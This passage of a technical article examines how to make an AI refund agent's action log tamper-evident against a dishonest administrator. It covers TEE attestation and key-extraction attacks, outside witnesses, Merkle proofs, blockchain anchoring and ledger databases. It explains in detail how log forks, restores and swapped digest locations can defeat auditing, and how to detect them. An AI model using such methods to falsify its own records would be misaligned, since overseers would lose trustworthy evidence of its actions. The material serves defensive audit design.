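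Intel could revoke that key because the researchers had made the forgeries public, but an administrator who steals a key to hide a payment has good reason to keep the theft secret. Revocation also invalidates the genuine quotes from before the theft, so auditors still need to know when they received each one.

An attacker may steal a key long before the log exists. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod worried that someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor months or years before a company installs it, and asked whether the company could renew the keys, inspect the machine and then lock it away. A November 2025 copy of the page shows no replies. Sakurai suggests that companies reset SGX's stored platform data when they install a machine, which at least addresses the same worry.

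### Evidence from two manufacturers

The refund company could have an Intel machine and an AMD machine each sign every log head, and the auditor could require both signatures. An attacker with Milan's root seed would still lack the Intel machine's signature. But TEE.fail affects both manufacturers, so one person with access to both machines could forge both signatures with much the same equipment. To guard against this, the machines would have to be in different places, under different people's control.

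*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence from the chip manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator. The TEE's evidence identifies a TPM or virtual TPM on the host, and the operator certifies that this TPM is its own. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, helped design the method.

Sakurai objects that the TPM adds weaknesses, such as the one exploited by TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack that timed a TPM's operations and needed no physical access. The TPM also takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a quote, but that delay hardly matters in a weekly audit. The added weaknesses matter more, though an attacker would usually have to defeat the TPM as well as the TEE.

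### Putting the server in someone else's building

Since the attacks require physical access, the auditor can ask for proof that the machine is kept where the suspect can't reach it. Intel advises customers to consider how the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking a machine's location or accepting only processors on an approved list.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses an extra certificate to tie attestation to a particular machine. The organisation that manages the machine signs the processor's permanent identifier, and the verifier compares this with the identifier in the attestation evidence. If the refund administrator extracts a key from a machine at home, the manufacturer's certificate still links that key to the home machine's processor, so the identifiers don't match. The check added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The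 organisation can also withdraw its certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

Similar schemes exist for single manufacturers. AMD can give a registered cloud provider keys specific to that provider for signing SEV-SNP evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for a signed statement that an SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner.

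But the refund company could sign a truthful certificate for the server in its own office, so the auditor needs a certificate from an organisation with no stake in the result. *Attestable Audit* suggests cloud providers, which keep their machines in guarded buildings, often at undisclosed locations. A customer who rents a virtual machine there normally can't open the case or change the host's firmware, so the refund administrator couldn't carry out TEE.fail or Shen and Qin's attack. Renting only floor space in a data centre gives weaker protection, because the company's staff may still be allowed to open their server.

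Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the TEE.fail attack on BuilderNet, an Ethereum system that Flashbots works on. Flashbots made a related argument in response, saying that the researchers had attacked a lab copy and that the production system runs under different physical conditions. That defence is fair, but it also means that users of the production system depend on whoever guards the hardware.

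Controlled premises are probably the best of these remedies for a company that can use them. They don't help if the cloud provider's staff collude with the administrator, or if the provider is the company whose agent the auditor is investigating.

### Evidence that left before the dispute

The company can also send each quote to an outside party as soon as the server produces it. This limits the damage from an extracted key, but how much depends on when the theft took place:

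| When someone extracted the key | What Wednesday's quote shows, if the auditor received it that day | What Friday's quote shows |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The log head and the software on Wednesday | The log head and the software on Friday |
| On Thursday | The log head and the software on Wednesday | Only which log head the administrator presented |
| Before Wednesday | Only which log head the company presented on Wednesday | Only which log head the administrator presented |

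The auditor usually won't know which row applies, but in all three, Wednesday's log head still exposes any later change to the entries it covers.

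## Could an outside witness do the job without special hardware?

Wednesday's log head exposes a later change whether or not a security chip signed it. The refund company could therefore use a much simpler defence, sending the log head and the number of entries to a witness outside its control so that the auditor can compare them with the log on Friday. The check needs no TPM or TEE, and the auditor doesn't have to trust Intel or AMD.

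### Forty bytes on Wednesday evening

A checkpoint can consist of a 32-byte log head and an 8-byte count. Suppose a witness received one at entry 10,000 on Wednesday, and the agent kept working, so that the genuine log has 12,000 entries by Friday. The administrator has three plans, and each of them fails:

- **The rewritten log.** Without entry 7,214, the head at entry 10,000 comes out different.
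- **The backup.** It ends at entry 7,000, so it is 3,000 entries short of the checkpoint. If the administrator fills it up with invented refunds, the count is right but the head is wrong.
- **The other machine.** Its log never held the payment, so its head is wrong too. It doesn't matter that the machine is genuine.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) made the general argument in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assumed that nobody can trust the machine that keeps the log, even at the start. The machine has to keep proving to auditors that it has not changed past entries, and at least one auditor has to be honest. They pointed out that the security of trusted hardware depends on resisting an attacker with complete physical access, and argued that their own scheme rests on simpler assumptions. The attacks on server TEEs since 2024 have strengthened that argument.

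### How a short proof connects two log heads

With a hash chain, an auditor who holds Wednesday's head needs every entry added since then to verify that Friday's head continues the same log. This is easy with 2,000 refunds, but awkward for a witness that checks every hour or shouldn't read customers' data.

A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and *RFC 9162* calls it a consistency proof. The RFC specifies version 2 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

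Take the four-entry tree from earlier, where a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂). When the log had three entries, its root was H(a ‖ h₃). With the fourth entry, the root becomes H(a ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)). A witness who holds the old root receives the new one, together with a, h₃ and h₄, and does two calculations:

1. It computes H(a ‖ h₃) and compares the result with the old root.
2. It computes H(a ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)) and compares the result with the new root.

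If both match, the two trees share a and h₃, so the first three entries are the same in both and the fourth was added. Changing entry 2 would change a. If a forger sends the new a, the old root won't match, and if the forger sends the original a, the new root won't match.

For the refund log, the proof from 10,000 to 12,000 entries takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Five cover the original entries, in blocks of 8,192, 1,024, 512, 256 and 16. The other five cover the 2,000 new entries, in blocks of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 1,760. The witness combines the first five to get Wednesday's root, and all ten to get Friday's. Entry 7,214 is in the block of 8,192, so removing it changes that block's hash and the proof fails.

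Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries. For 10,000 entries, that is 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. Before hashing, they also put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

The difference in proof size grows with the log. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen event is present. Their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

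They also extended the tree so that an auditor can search it and check that the results are complete. Each node stores the largest amount below it, and the hashes cover these amounts. The refund auditor could ask for every refund above $500. For each branch left out, the company would send only its hash and its largest amount, and the auditor would check that none of those amounts is over $500. A $900 refund in entry 7,214 would have to be among the results, and the auditor wouldn't see the small refunds. This works only if the agent logged the right amounts.

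### Why one witness may not be enough

The company could send the genuine log's checkpoints to one witness and a false log's checkpoints to another, then direct the auditor to the second witness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different people inconsistent versions of the log. Their specification does not cover the remedy, and they say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

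One remedy, which Crosby and Wallach suggest, is for a log's users to share its signed heads with each other. They note that not every auditor has to check every head, as long as some honest auditor does.

Another option is cosigning, in which several witnesses sign each checkpoint and the auditor accepts it only with enough signatures. An honest witness signs a new checkpoint only if a consistency proof connects it to the last one that witness signed. With *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, two conflicting checkpoints can both pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses signed both. If the auditor requires four signatures from five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to cheat. If it requires three, one dishonest witness would be enough. But requiring more signatures makes the system easier to stall. When four of five must sign, two unreachable witnesses can hold up every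 checkpoint.

The auditor also has to record the log's name and public key at the start, as with a TPM's key, to know which log the witnesses are signing for. Otherwise the company could register a second log under another name, and honest witnesses would sign its checkpoints too.

Certificate Transparency also benefits from the parties who use its logs. Its designers intended browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, which gives certificate issuers a strong reason to log what they issue. Policies often require receipts from two or more logs, according to a 2026 IETF draft. Website owners can also watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

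The refund company could use part of this approach without special hardware. If the payment company agreed to reject any refund whose entry was not in a cosigned checkpoint, an unlogged refund would fail. But this would require a change at the payment company, and most of the services an agent calls have no such arrangement. The refund log also has no equivalent of the website owner, because no outsider is watching it for entries that shouldn't be there.

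### Timestamps, storage, blockchains and hosted witnesses

A company can choose between several kinds of witness, which differ in what they keep and in whose help a forger would need:

| Form | What the outsider keeps | Who would have to collude with the administrator | How long a new entry stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp (RFC 3161) | Often nothing, because the company keeps the signed time | The timestamp authority | Until the next timestamp |
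| Write-once storage | The entries themselves, or just the heads | The storage provider | Until the next upload |
| Blockchain anchor | A log head that anyone can read | Enough of the blockchain's operators to rewrite it | Until the blockchain has settled the next anchor |
| Hosted witness | A head and a count | The witness, or enough of a group | Until the next checkpoint |

A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the date and time, so an administrator who rewrites the log on Friday can't get it dated Wednesday. The timestamp proves that a log existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only log or is still the newest. The backup from entry 7,000 has a genuine timestamp from a few days earlier, and a company that keeps two logs can get timestamps for both. The auditor can make up for this by requiring the company to send a new timestamp every hour, but then the auditor is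 acting as the witness.

Write-once storage prevents files from being deleted or overwritten for a set period, and the large cloud providers all offer it. It is the only option in the table that can save the entries as well as their fingerprints, so the auditor could still read entry 7,214 after the administrator had wiped the server. It gives much weaker protection on the company's own disks, where the rule is often enforced only by software and an administrator with physical access can get around it. Even in the cloud, the administrator could fill a second store with a false log and show the auditor that one.

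Halo-record uses the simplest kind of witness, a party that stores a record count and the head of the hash chain. Without a witness, according to Help Net Security, an operator can "delete the embarrassing Tuesday", recompute the chain and still have a consistent file. Halo-record's documentation says anyone can run a witness, but that proving something to a customer requires one the customer has reason to trust. Its example command writes the checkpoints to a local file, which the refund administrator could replace along with the log. A hosted witness avoids that problem, but if the operator pays for it, the witness depends on income from the company it is supposed to check, the same conflict of interest that financial auditors have.

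This check cannot show that a log is complete, although the documentation calls its result a "completeness verdict". As the documentation acknowledges, an operator can also choose not to write a record at all, and a witness who holds only a count and a hash cannot detect this.

### Agent Flight Recorder: the price of a shorter gap

Some earlier systems ran the audit log itself on a blockchain. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes the drawbacks: several machines have to take part, and each entry waits for the blockchain to settle a block. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish only a 32-byte value for each batch of entries, plus a link to the one before:

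1. The recorder adds each of the agent's actions to a hash chain.
2. After a batch of, say, 100 entries, it builds a Merkle tree over them with root Mₜ.
3. It computes Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), so that each value also depends on every earlier batch.
4. It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain.

Smaller batches leave entries exposed for less time but cost more. The estimates below are for 100,000 entries, either on Ethereum itself or on a cheaper network built on top of it. The exposure times are for the refund agent, at 1,000 entries a day.

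| Entries per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | $0.23 | $689 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, then calculated dollar costs from assumed prices, so the real cost could be quite different. They also assumed one entry a second, which would fill a batch of 100 in under two minutes. A slow agent would do better to anchor at set intervals, or to anchor every payment immediately. At the assumed prices, anchoring each of the refund agent's 1,000 daily entries separately would cost about $2.30 a day.

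The tests covered four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain caught nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed those at the last entry, because no later entry depended on its hash. Adding Merkle trees caught all ten. Both results apply to a forger who leaves the other hashes unchanged, but the refund administrator would recompute them.

The fork test is the closest to the refund case. Each trial recorded a second, internally valid version of the log and compared it with the published values. The hash chain and the Merkle trees caught none of the ten forks, and anchoring caught all of them. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mostly confirms that the code works.

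The blockchain doesn't hold the log, so if the administrator destroys every copy, the published value proves only that a log existed. An operator can also delay publishing, and nobody will notice unless someone is watching for the next value. The auditor also has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, the administrator could publish a value for a false log from a new account.

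Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamp authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides can agree on one beforehand, as the refund company and its auditor probably can. Blockchain anchoring is more useful between companies that end up in a dispute without having chosen a neutral party.

### NovaFabric: sealed records with pieces missing

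*NovaFabric*, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), combines most of these methods. It packs each run of an agent into a signed file, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters the file in a Merkle log whose checkpoints several witnesses can cosign. It can also use write-once storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If someone deletes a file that was in the log, an auditor with an earlier checkpoint can prove it is missing.

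In tests, verification rejected a file after someone had changed a field, removed the seal or altered the timestamp. The tests did not include a full replacement by someone with the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. The evaluation also doesn't report a test of the witnesses, and no independently written program has yet verified one of these files.

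Across 100 runs of ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model and every expected tool call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But on average, its files contained only 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario called for, mainly because the software cannot yet capture the rest.

Programming mistakes had caused an earlier version to silently lose all records of network calls, file changes and human approvals. In another test, the server reported success for 41,774 uploads while writing nothing to its index and logging no error. Neither failure was deliberate. A witness would still have accepted checkpoints for the incomplete files, and in the refund case the missing human approvals could have been the records the auditor needed.

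### What the witness cannot know

The witness receives a hash and a number, and has no evidence about how the company produced them. Suppose the refund company sends its first checkpoint on Wednesday evening, but the administrator had already replaced entry 7,214 on Tuesday. The witness signs the checkpoint of the false log, and the genuine log then fails the check. The signature may make the forgery more convincing, because an independent party has now dated it.

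The same thing can happen on a smaller scale between any two checkpoints. If the company sends one at entry 7,200 and the next at entry 7,300, the administrator has about two hours after the payment to replace its log entry with a harmless one.

Crosby and Wallach avoid part of this problem by trusting the clients, the programs that submit events to the log, to submit each event correctly and immediately pass the new log head to an auditor. That trust is reasonable when many independent companies share one log, but the refund log's only client is the agent, which runs on the administrator's server.

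Attestation can help with some of these gaps:

| What the auditor wants to know | What a witness shows | What attestation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed or removed entries from before the last checkpoint? | Any change is detectable | Nothing |
| Has anyone changed entries since the last checkpoint? | Nothing | Protection for those entries, if the recorder runs in a TEE and uses a counter |
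| Did someone rewrite the log before its first checkpoint? | Nothing, because it accepts the false log | Evidence against it, if the auditor enrolled the recorder's key when the log began |
| Which software wrote the entries? | Nothing | The software's measurement |
| Did the agent make payments without logging them? | Nothing | Evidence against it, if every payment has to pass through the attested recorder |
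| Did a manager really approve entry 7,214? | Nothing | Nothing, unless the approval also passed through the recorder |
| What did a deleted entry contain? | Nothing, unless the witness keeps the entries | Nothing |

How useful the hardware is therefore depends on whom the company wants to guard against. Frequent checkpoints provide nearly all the protection against Thursday's intruder, and a TEE would mostly add expense. A TEE is more useful if the auditor suspects the people who set up the server.

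### An attested recorder that reports to witnesses

A company can use both by having the recorder itself send the checkpoints, so that the administrator never gets to choose what the witnesses receive. *AQUAREUM* (2020) pairs trusted hardware with a blockchain in a similar way, for a ledger that one organisation runs. For the refund log, the procedure could be:

1. The recorder starts in a TEE, creates a signing key there and sends the witnesses its attestation evidence, which covers the public key. The witnesses and the auditor store the key with an entry count of zero.
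2. When the agent requests a refund, the recorder logs it, signs the new head and count, and sends them to the witnesses with a consistency proof.
3. Each witness checks the signature and the proof, adds the time, signs the checkpoint and returns it.
4. Once enough witnesses have signed, the recorder releases the payment. The recorder holds the only payment credential, so the agent cannot go around it.
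5. If the recorder restarts, it sends the witnesses a nonce and asks for the newest checkpoint. It refuses to continue from an older log.
6. On Friday, the auditor gets the latest checkpoint directly from the witnesses, then asks the server for a log that matches it.

In this design the witnesses also replace the monotonic counter. If the administrator restores the backup from entry 7,000, the recorder checks with the witnesses, finds that the log had reached entry 12,000, and stops. If the administrator starts a second copy of the recorder from the same sealed file, the witnesses reject whichever copy sends a conflicting head.

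Disconnecting the server from the network stops the payments, so the administrator can't use an outage to make an unrecorded payment. The company has to accept that refunds will also stop during an accidental outage. The recorder should send a checkpoint at regular intervals even when there are no new entries, so the witnesses can tell a quiet day from a blocked connection.

An administrator who extracts the recorder's key can sign false entries from then on, but the witnesses will still reject changes to entries they have already covered. Dishonest witnesses can't sign for the recorder, but they could falsely tell a restarted recorder that entry 7,213 was the newest. The recorder would then continue from there and sign a different history. A hardware counter on the server would catch this, so a company that doubts its witnesses has a reason to keep one.

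## How does this work for a database whose contents change?

The methods described so far rely on the rule that a log changes only when its keeper adds an entry. In a database, users also change and delete rows. The refund agent might have a task table in which each refund goes from "requested" to "approved" to "paid", and a memory in which it rewrites its notes about a customer after every conversation.

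An auditor would learn very little from a hash of the database file. The hash changes with every update, and also when the software compacts its files without changing any rows. Administrators also restore backups after mistakes and move databases to new servers. A restore that fixes a failed update can look the same as one that removes the record of an unauthorised payment. Queries are also a problem, because they return only part of the data. An auditor who asks for all refunds above $500 can't tell from the result whether a row is missing.

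Part of the solution is to keep a log of changes to the tables. If the administrator changes a refund from $900 to $90, the table shows $90, but the log contains both amounts. Anyone with the complete log can replay it to rebuild the table, so a trustworthy log head protects the table too.

### Microsoft's ledger tables

*SQL Ledger* (Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of this for Microsoft's Azure SQL Database, and SQL Server has also included it since the 2022 edition. The feature offers two kinds of table. An updatable ledger table lets users change and delete rows, and keeps every earlier version in a history table. An append-only ledger table accepts only new rows, so it suits a record of an agent's actions.

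Changes to a database happen in transactions, groups of changes that succeed or fail together. According to Microsoft, the software hashes them as follows:

1. It hashes each row version that a transaction changed and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
2. It combines the roots of several transactions in another Merkle tree. The root of this tree, Bⱼ, represents a block of transactions.
3. It links the block to the one before: dⱼ = H(Bⱼ ‖ dⱼ₋₁).

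The newest dⱼ is the "database digest", which serves as the log head for all the ledger tables. The software can upload a digest to outside storage every 30 seconds if something has changed. The refund agent writes an entry about every 86 seconds on average, so the administrator would have very little time to replace an entry before a digest covered it.

To verify the database, the software recomputes the hashes from the current and history tables and compares them with the saved digests. An administrator who controls the machine can still edit the database files directly. Microsoft acknowledges that the ledger can only detect such edits, not prevent them.

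Ordinary maintenance doesn't cause false alarms. Microsoft's *Ledger considerations and limitations* explains that the software ignores empty values when it hashes a row, so adding an optional column leaves the old hashes valid. When someone drops a table, the software renames and hides it but keeps the data for later checks.

However, a company cannot convert an existing table into a ledger table, so it has to copy the rows into a new one. The administrator could leave out the unauthorised payment while copying, and the digests would then protect the incomplete copy. The auditor should therefore compare the two tables before the company deletes the old one.

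### Swapping the whole database

Suppose the administrator builds a new database without the payment and turns on the ledger feature. Like a rewritten hash chain, the new database passes verification unless the auditor has an earlier digest, such as Wednesday's, from storage that the administrator can't change.

The auditor has to get that digest from the right place. The database holds a list of the locations where it has stored digests, and Microsoft's sample verification script reads this list. The administrator could change the list to point to storage with false digests. Microsoft's *Database verification* tells users to inspect the locations for this reason. The refund auditor should record the location when the ledger starts and fetch the digests directly from there.

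The verification procedure also runs inside the database server, so an administrator who modified the server's software could make it report success for any data. To avoid this, the auditor can load a copy of the database onto a separate machine and verify it there, or require attestation evidence for the server.

Microsoft supports storing the digests in Azure's ordinary cloud storage with a rule against changing files, and the customer must lock that rule. It also supports Azure Confidential Ledger, a service that runs in TEEs, and recommends it to customers who worry about highly privileged administrators. SQL Server can upload digests automatically only to the ordinary storage, so a company with its own SQL Server would have to send them to Azure Confidential Ledger some other way.

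A gap between digests can have a harmless cause, because the software produces none when nothing changes. If the company keeps a second copy of the database in another region, the software also waits until new data has reached that copy. This prevents a digest from covering data that the company might lose in a regional failure, but an administrator could delay the digests by interrupting the copying. As with checkpoints sent to a witness, adding test rows regularly would make a long gap unusual and therefore easier to notice.

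### What a point-in-time restore leaves behind

Azure SQL Database files its digests under the database's name and creation time. A restore to an earlier point gives the database a new creation time, so later digests go into a new folder. Suppose the log has reached 10,500 entries on Thursday, when the administrator restores the refund database to its state at entry 7,000. The auditor will find one folder with digests up to Thursday and another that starts after the restore. Each digest includes the time of the last transaction it covers, which helps the auditor work out how far back the restore went.

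The restored database may still pass verification, because Microsoft designed the check to work across restores, which customers often have good reasons to perform. To find out whether a restore took place, the auditor also has to look at the folders. They can show that the company discarded several days of entries, but not why.

The evidence is weaker on some versions. On SQL Server, the creation time is when someone first turned on digest uploads. On Azure SQL Managed Instance, Microsoft's hosted version of SQL Server, the administrator has to change the folder by hand after restoring an ordinary backup file, and a dishonest administrator may not do so.

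### What verification costs, and who runs it

Verification reads every row in the ledger and history tables, so Microsoft recommends running it outside busy hours and lets customers limit it to certain tables. For a refund log of 12,000 entries, the hashing itself would probably take less than a second.

There is less independent evidence about how much the ledger slows everyday work. *VeriBench* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared six systems, including SQL Ledger and the Confidential Consortium Framework. To compare the commercial products on equal terms, it used open-source re-implementations, and its version of SQL Ledger left out the SQL layer and checked every transaction immediately. The measured speeds are useful for comparing designs but don't show how much a customer's own database would slow down.

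Pieter Vanhove of Microsoft writes in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable* (2026) that many customers set up ledger tables but never run the verification procedure. If the refund company is one of them, the administrator's forgery could go unnoticed even if every digest is stored safely.

### The Confidential Consortium Framework

Ledger tables let an auditor detect tampering after it happens. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes CCF, open-source software from Microsoft that also tries to prevent tampering. CCF runs the same application in TEEs on several machines, called nodes, and keeps a shared ledger of transactions. Azure Confidential Ledger is a hosted service that uses CCF.

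CCF separates the operators, who run the nodes, from a consortium that governs the service. For the refund database, the company's administrator could be the operator, while the company, the payment company and the auditor formed the consortium. The service would work roughly like this:

1. The first node starts in a TEE and creates a service key there. Its attestation evidence connects the key to the measured software.
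2. Each further node presents its own evidence. The service admits it only if the consortium has approved that software, and then shares the service key with it.
3. When the agent records a refund, the nodes copy the transaction to one another. It becomes final once a majority have it.
4. The service regularly signs the root of a Merkle tree over its transactions.
5. The agent or the payment company can ask for a receipt, which contains the hashes that connect one transaction to a signed root, and certificates that lead back to the service key.

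Anyone who knows the service key can check a receipt without contacting the service. If the payment company has a receipt for the $900 refund, the administrator cannot plausibly deny that the entry existed. But a receipt doesn't show whether other transactions are missing, and the payment company has to ask for its receipt before there is a dispute.

Yue and colleagues note that the CCF version available in 2023 tolerated nodes that crash but not nodes that send false messages. The design therefore relies on the TEEs to prevent such messages. An administrator who can open the servers could use an attack such as TEE.fail to undermine the attestation that admits new nodes, so the consortium should require the machines to be kept in a guarded data centre.

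### Disaster recovery changes the service's identity

A CCF service with five nodes can lose two and continue. If it loses three, it no longer has a majority, and the operator may have to start a new service from the ledger files on disk. This is a legitimate repair, but the operator could use it to roll back the database by supplying older files.

CCF makes the repair visible by giving the recovered service a new key. A client that stored the old key will reject the new service until someone tells it to accept the change. The consortium's members must vote to open the recovered service, so the operator cannot open it alone. A required number of members must also contribute their shares of a recovery key before the service can decrypt its private data.

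Suppose the refund administrator shuts down three nodes on Thursday and supplies ledger files that end at entry 7,000. The auditor, as a consortium member, should refuse to approve the recovery until the operator accounts for every later receipt or checkpoint. The payment company's receipt for entry 7,214 would show that the files are incomplete. If nobody outside the company holds anything later than entry 7,000, the members know a recovery took place but cannot tell how many entries were lost.

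These protections depend on how people use them. If the agent's software automatically downloads and accepts whichever service key is current, nobody will notice that the key has changed. If the refund company appoints all the members, it can approve its own rollback.

### Can the auditor trust the answer to a query?

Even a database with an intact history can give a false answer. Yue and colleagues point out that hashes do not protect the tables and views that SQL Ledger uses to answer queries, so queries can return stale data. On Friday the auditor might ask for all refunds above $500 and get a list that omits the unauthorised one, although a full verification would have detected the change. Verifying the whole database before relying on any query would work for a small refund log, but it would be too slow for a bank with billions of rows.

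*EnclaveDB* (Priebe, Vaswani and Costa, 2018) puts the database engine, the sensitive tables and their indexes in an SGX enclave. The administrator can't edit a row or remove it from an index, because both are in protected memory. The database still writes its log to an ordinary disk, so the enclave checks that the log is intact and current when reading it back. The design is meant to keep data and query results correct even if the administrator is malicious or an intruder controls the operating system.

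Compared with a commercial in-memory database, EnclaveDB had an overhead of up to 40% on TPC-C, a standard test that imitates a wholesale business. On a test that mostly reads data, the overhead was about 15%, according to a blog summary of *EnclaveDB* (2018). Enclaves were small at the time, so the tests used a performance model to simulate large ones, and real hardware may give different results.

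EnclaveDB also runs queries that the developer compiled beforehand, so the refund company would have to include the auditor's queries when it built the database. The auditor would want to know that the query for "all refunds above $500" has no hidden exception.

Arasu, Chandramouli and colleagues (2021) describe FastVer, a key-value store, which is a simple database that looks up each record by a name or number. It has an added command called verify(), which they say detects unauthorised changes and checks that all the values the store has returned are consistent with earlier updates. They report 10 to 100 times the throughput of older methods that used only Merkle trees or only memory checks.

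*FastVer* also includes a software-checked proof that verify() catches every inconsistency unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash. That proof covers FastVer's design, and *FastVer2* (2023) extended the work to a provably correct monitor. With FastVer, the agent might act on a false record before the next call to verify() exposes it. A refund agent should therefore call verify() before it sends money, but could check routine lookups later.

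### Amazon's closure of QLDB

A company's proofs can also depend on a product that its supplier later withdraws. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised its Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) as allowing "third-party validation of data changes", but lists it among its *Services in Full Shutdown*, with a closing date of 31 July 2025.

According to AWS's tutorial, a customer verified a record in QLDB by requesting a digest, the record and a proof from the service, then recomputing the digest from the record and proof. Now that QLDB has closed, customers can't request new proofs, but those who saved all three items can still do the calculation. A customer who saved only the digest might still be able to recompute the hashes from a complete export of the database's history made before the closure, but not from an export of the current rows alone.

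The tutorial's steps don't include checking an AWS signature on the digest. If the refund company had used QLDB and now showed the auditor an old digest, the auditor would need a copy from someone other than the company to know it was genuine. While the service was running, the auditor could have requested a fresh digest, but it would have shown only the database's state at that time.

AWS suggested that customers who needed an audit trail move to Aurora PostgreSQL, another of its databases. Vanhove (2024) objected that Aurora keeps detailed audit logs but does not offer cryptographic verification. He was promoting Microsoft's ledger tables as a replacement, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difference. A customer who moved to Aurora could still have sent log heads to an outside witness, but would also have needed a trustworthy record of the move, because the old digests would not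 have matched the new database's format.

### A signed record for every restore

The refund company can make authorised restores recognisable by writing a record for each one. Suppose an update really does damage the task database on Thursday, and the company wants to return to the backup from entry 7,000. The record could contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Old state | Log head and count at entry 10,500 |
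| New state | Log head and count at entry 7,000 |
| Reason | Thursday's update damaged the task table |
| Approved by | The finance director and the auditor |
| Copy of the old database | Its hash, and the name of the outside party that holds it |

Both approvers sign the record with keys that the administrator cannot use, and the company sends it to its witnesses before restoring anything. The first new entry after the restore includes the record's hash. The witnesses would normally reject a log that went back to entry 7,000, but they can accept it if the restore record has the right signatures. An attested recorder can follow the same rule when it restarts.

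If the administrator restores the backup without such a record, the auditor can treat the restore as a hidden replacement. An approved restore still needs some scrutiny, because the administrator may have damaged the database deliberately. The auditor can compare the saved copy with the restored database, find the 3,500 entries that the restore removed, and see the unauthorised payment among them.

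A move to new database software needs a similar record. The old and new systems may store the same rows differently, so their hashes may not match. The company can export the rows from the old system in a fixed order and format, hash the export, and do the same on the new system after the move. If the two hashes match, the record can connect the old log head to the new one. The export has to include the history, or an administrator could use the move to discard earlier versions. The same method works for compaction that replaces old changes with a summary of the current rows, provided someone outside the company keeps the old changes for as long as the auditor may need them.

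### Deleting personal data and keeping the hashes

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, but deleting it from a hash chain breaks the chain. Microsoft's ledger tables do not let a company delete old rows from an append-only table or a history table, and dropping the whole table only hides it. A company that puts customers' names and messages directly into these tables may be unable to remove them.

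The usual remedy is to keep the personal data in an ordinary table and put only a hash of it in the ledger:

c = H(salt ‖ data)

The salt is a random number that the company stores with the data. When the company erases the data, it also deletes the salt. The ledger still contains c, so every later hash remains valid. The salt is necessary because some data are easy to guess. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card could hash them all within minutes to find the one that matches. Once a 32-byte salt has been deleted, nobody can feasibly test guesses against c.

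Backups will still contain the deleted data. The company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key, keep the keys out of the backups, and destroy the key when the customer asks for deletion.

Microsoft also offers a "ledger database", in which every table must be a ledger table. A company that wants to delete personal data should use a normal database with some ledger tables, or keep the personal data in a separate database.

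Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LedgerDB*, describe Alibaba's LedgerDB as a centralised alternative to a blockchain. *Auditable data structures* (2023), a survey, reports that LedgerDB has a built-in procedure for verified removal, but that outsiders cannot audit whether its history has stayed consistent. Yue and colleagues, however, list it among the systems that support auditors, so a company considering LedgerDB should test whether outsiders can audit its history before relying on it.

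An administrator can also use a customer's right to deletion as an excuse to hide a payment. If the ledger contains only a hash for entry 7,214, the administrator can erase the payment's details and claim that the customer asked for it. So the company should keep the amount, time, approval and a random customer number in the ledger, and allow deletion only of the name, contact details and messages. Each deletion also needs a signed record of the entry number, reason and approver, so that the auditor can ask to see the customer's request.

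An agent's memory is harder to protect this way. Many agents search their memory with vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and Microsoft's ledger tables support neither vector columns nor full-text search. The company can store the vectors in an ordinary table and a salted hash of each one in the ledger. Without the hashes, an administrator could change the vector for a note such as "refunds above $500 need a manager" so that the agent never finds it, while leaving the note itself untouched. The company should delete the vector along with the customer's text, because a vector can reveal much of the text.
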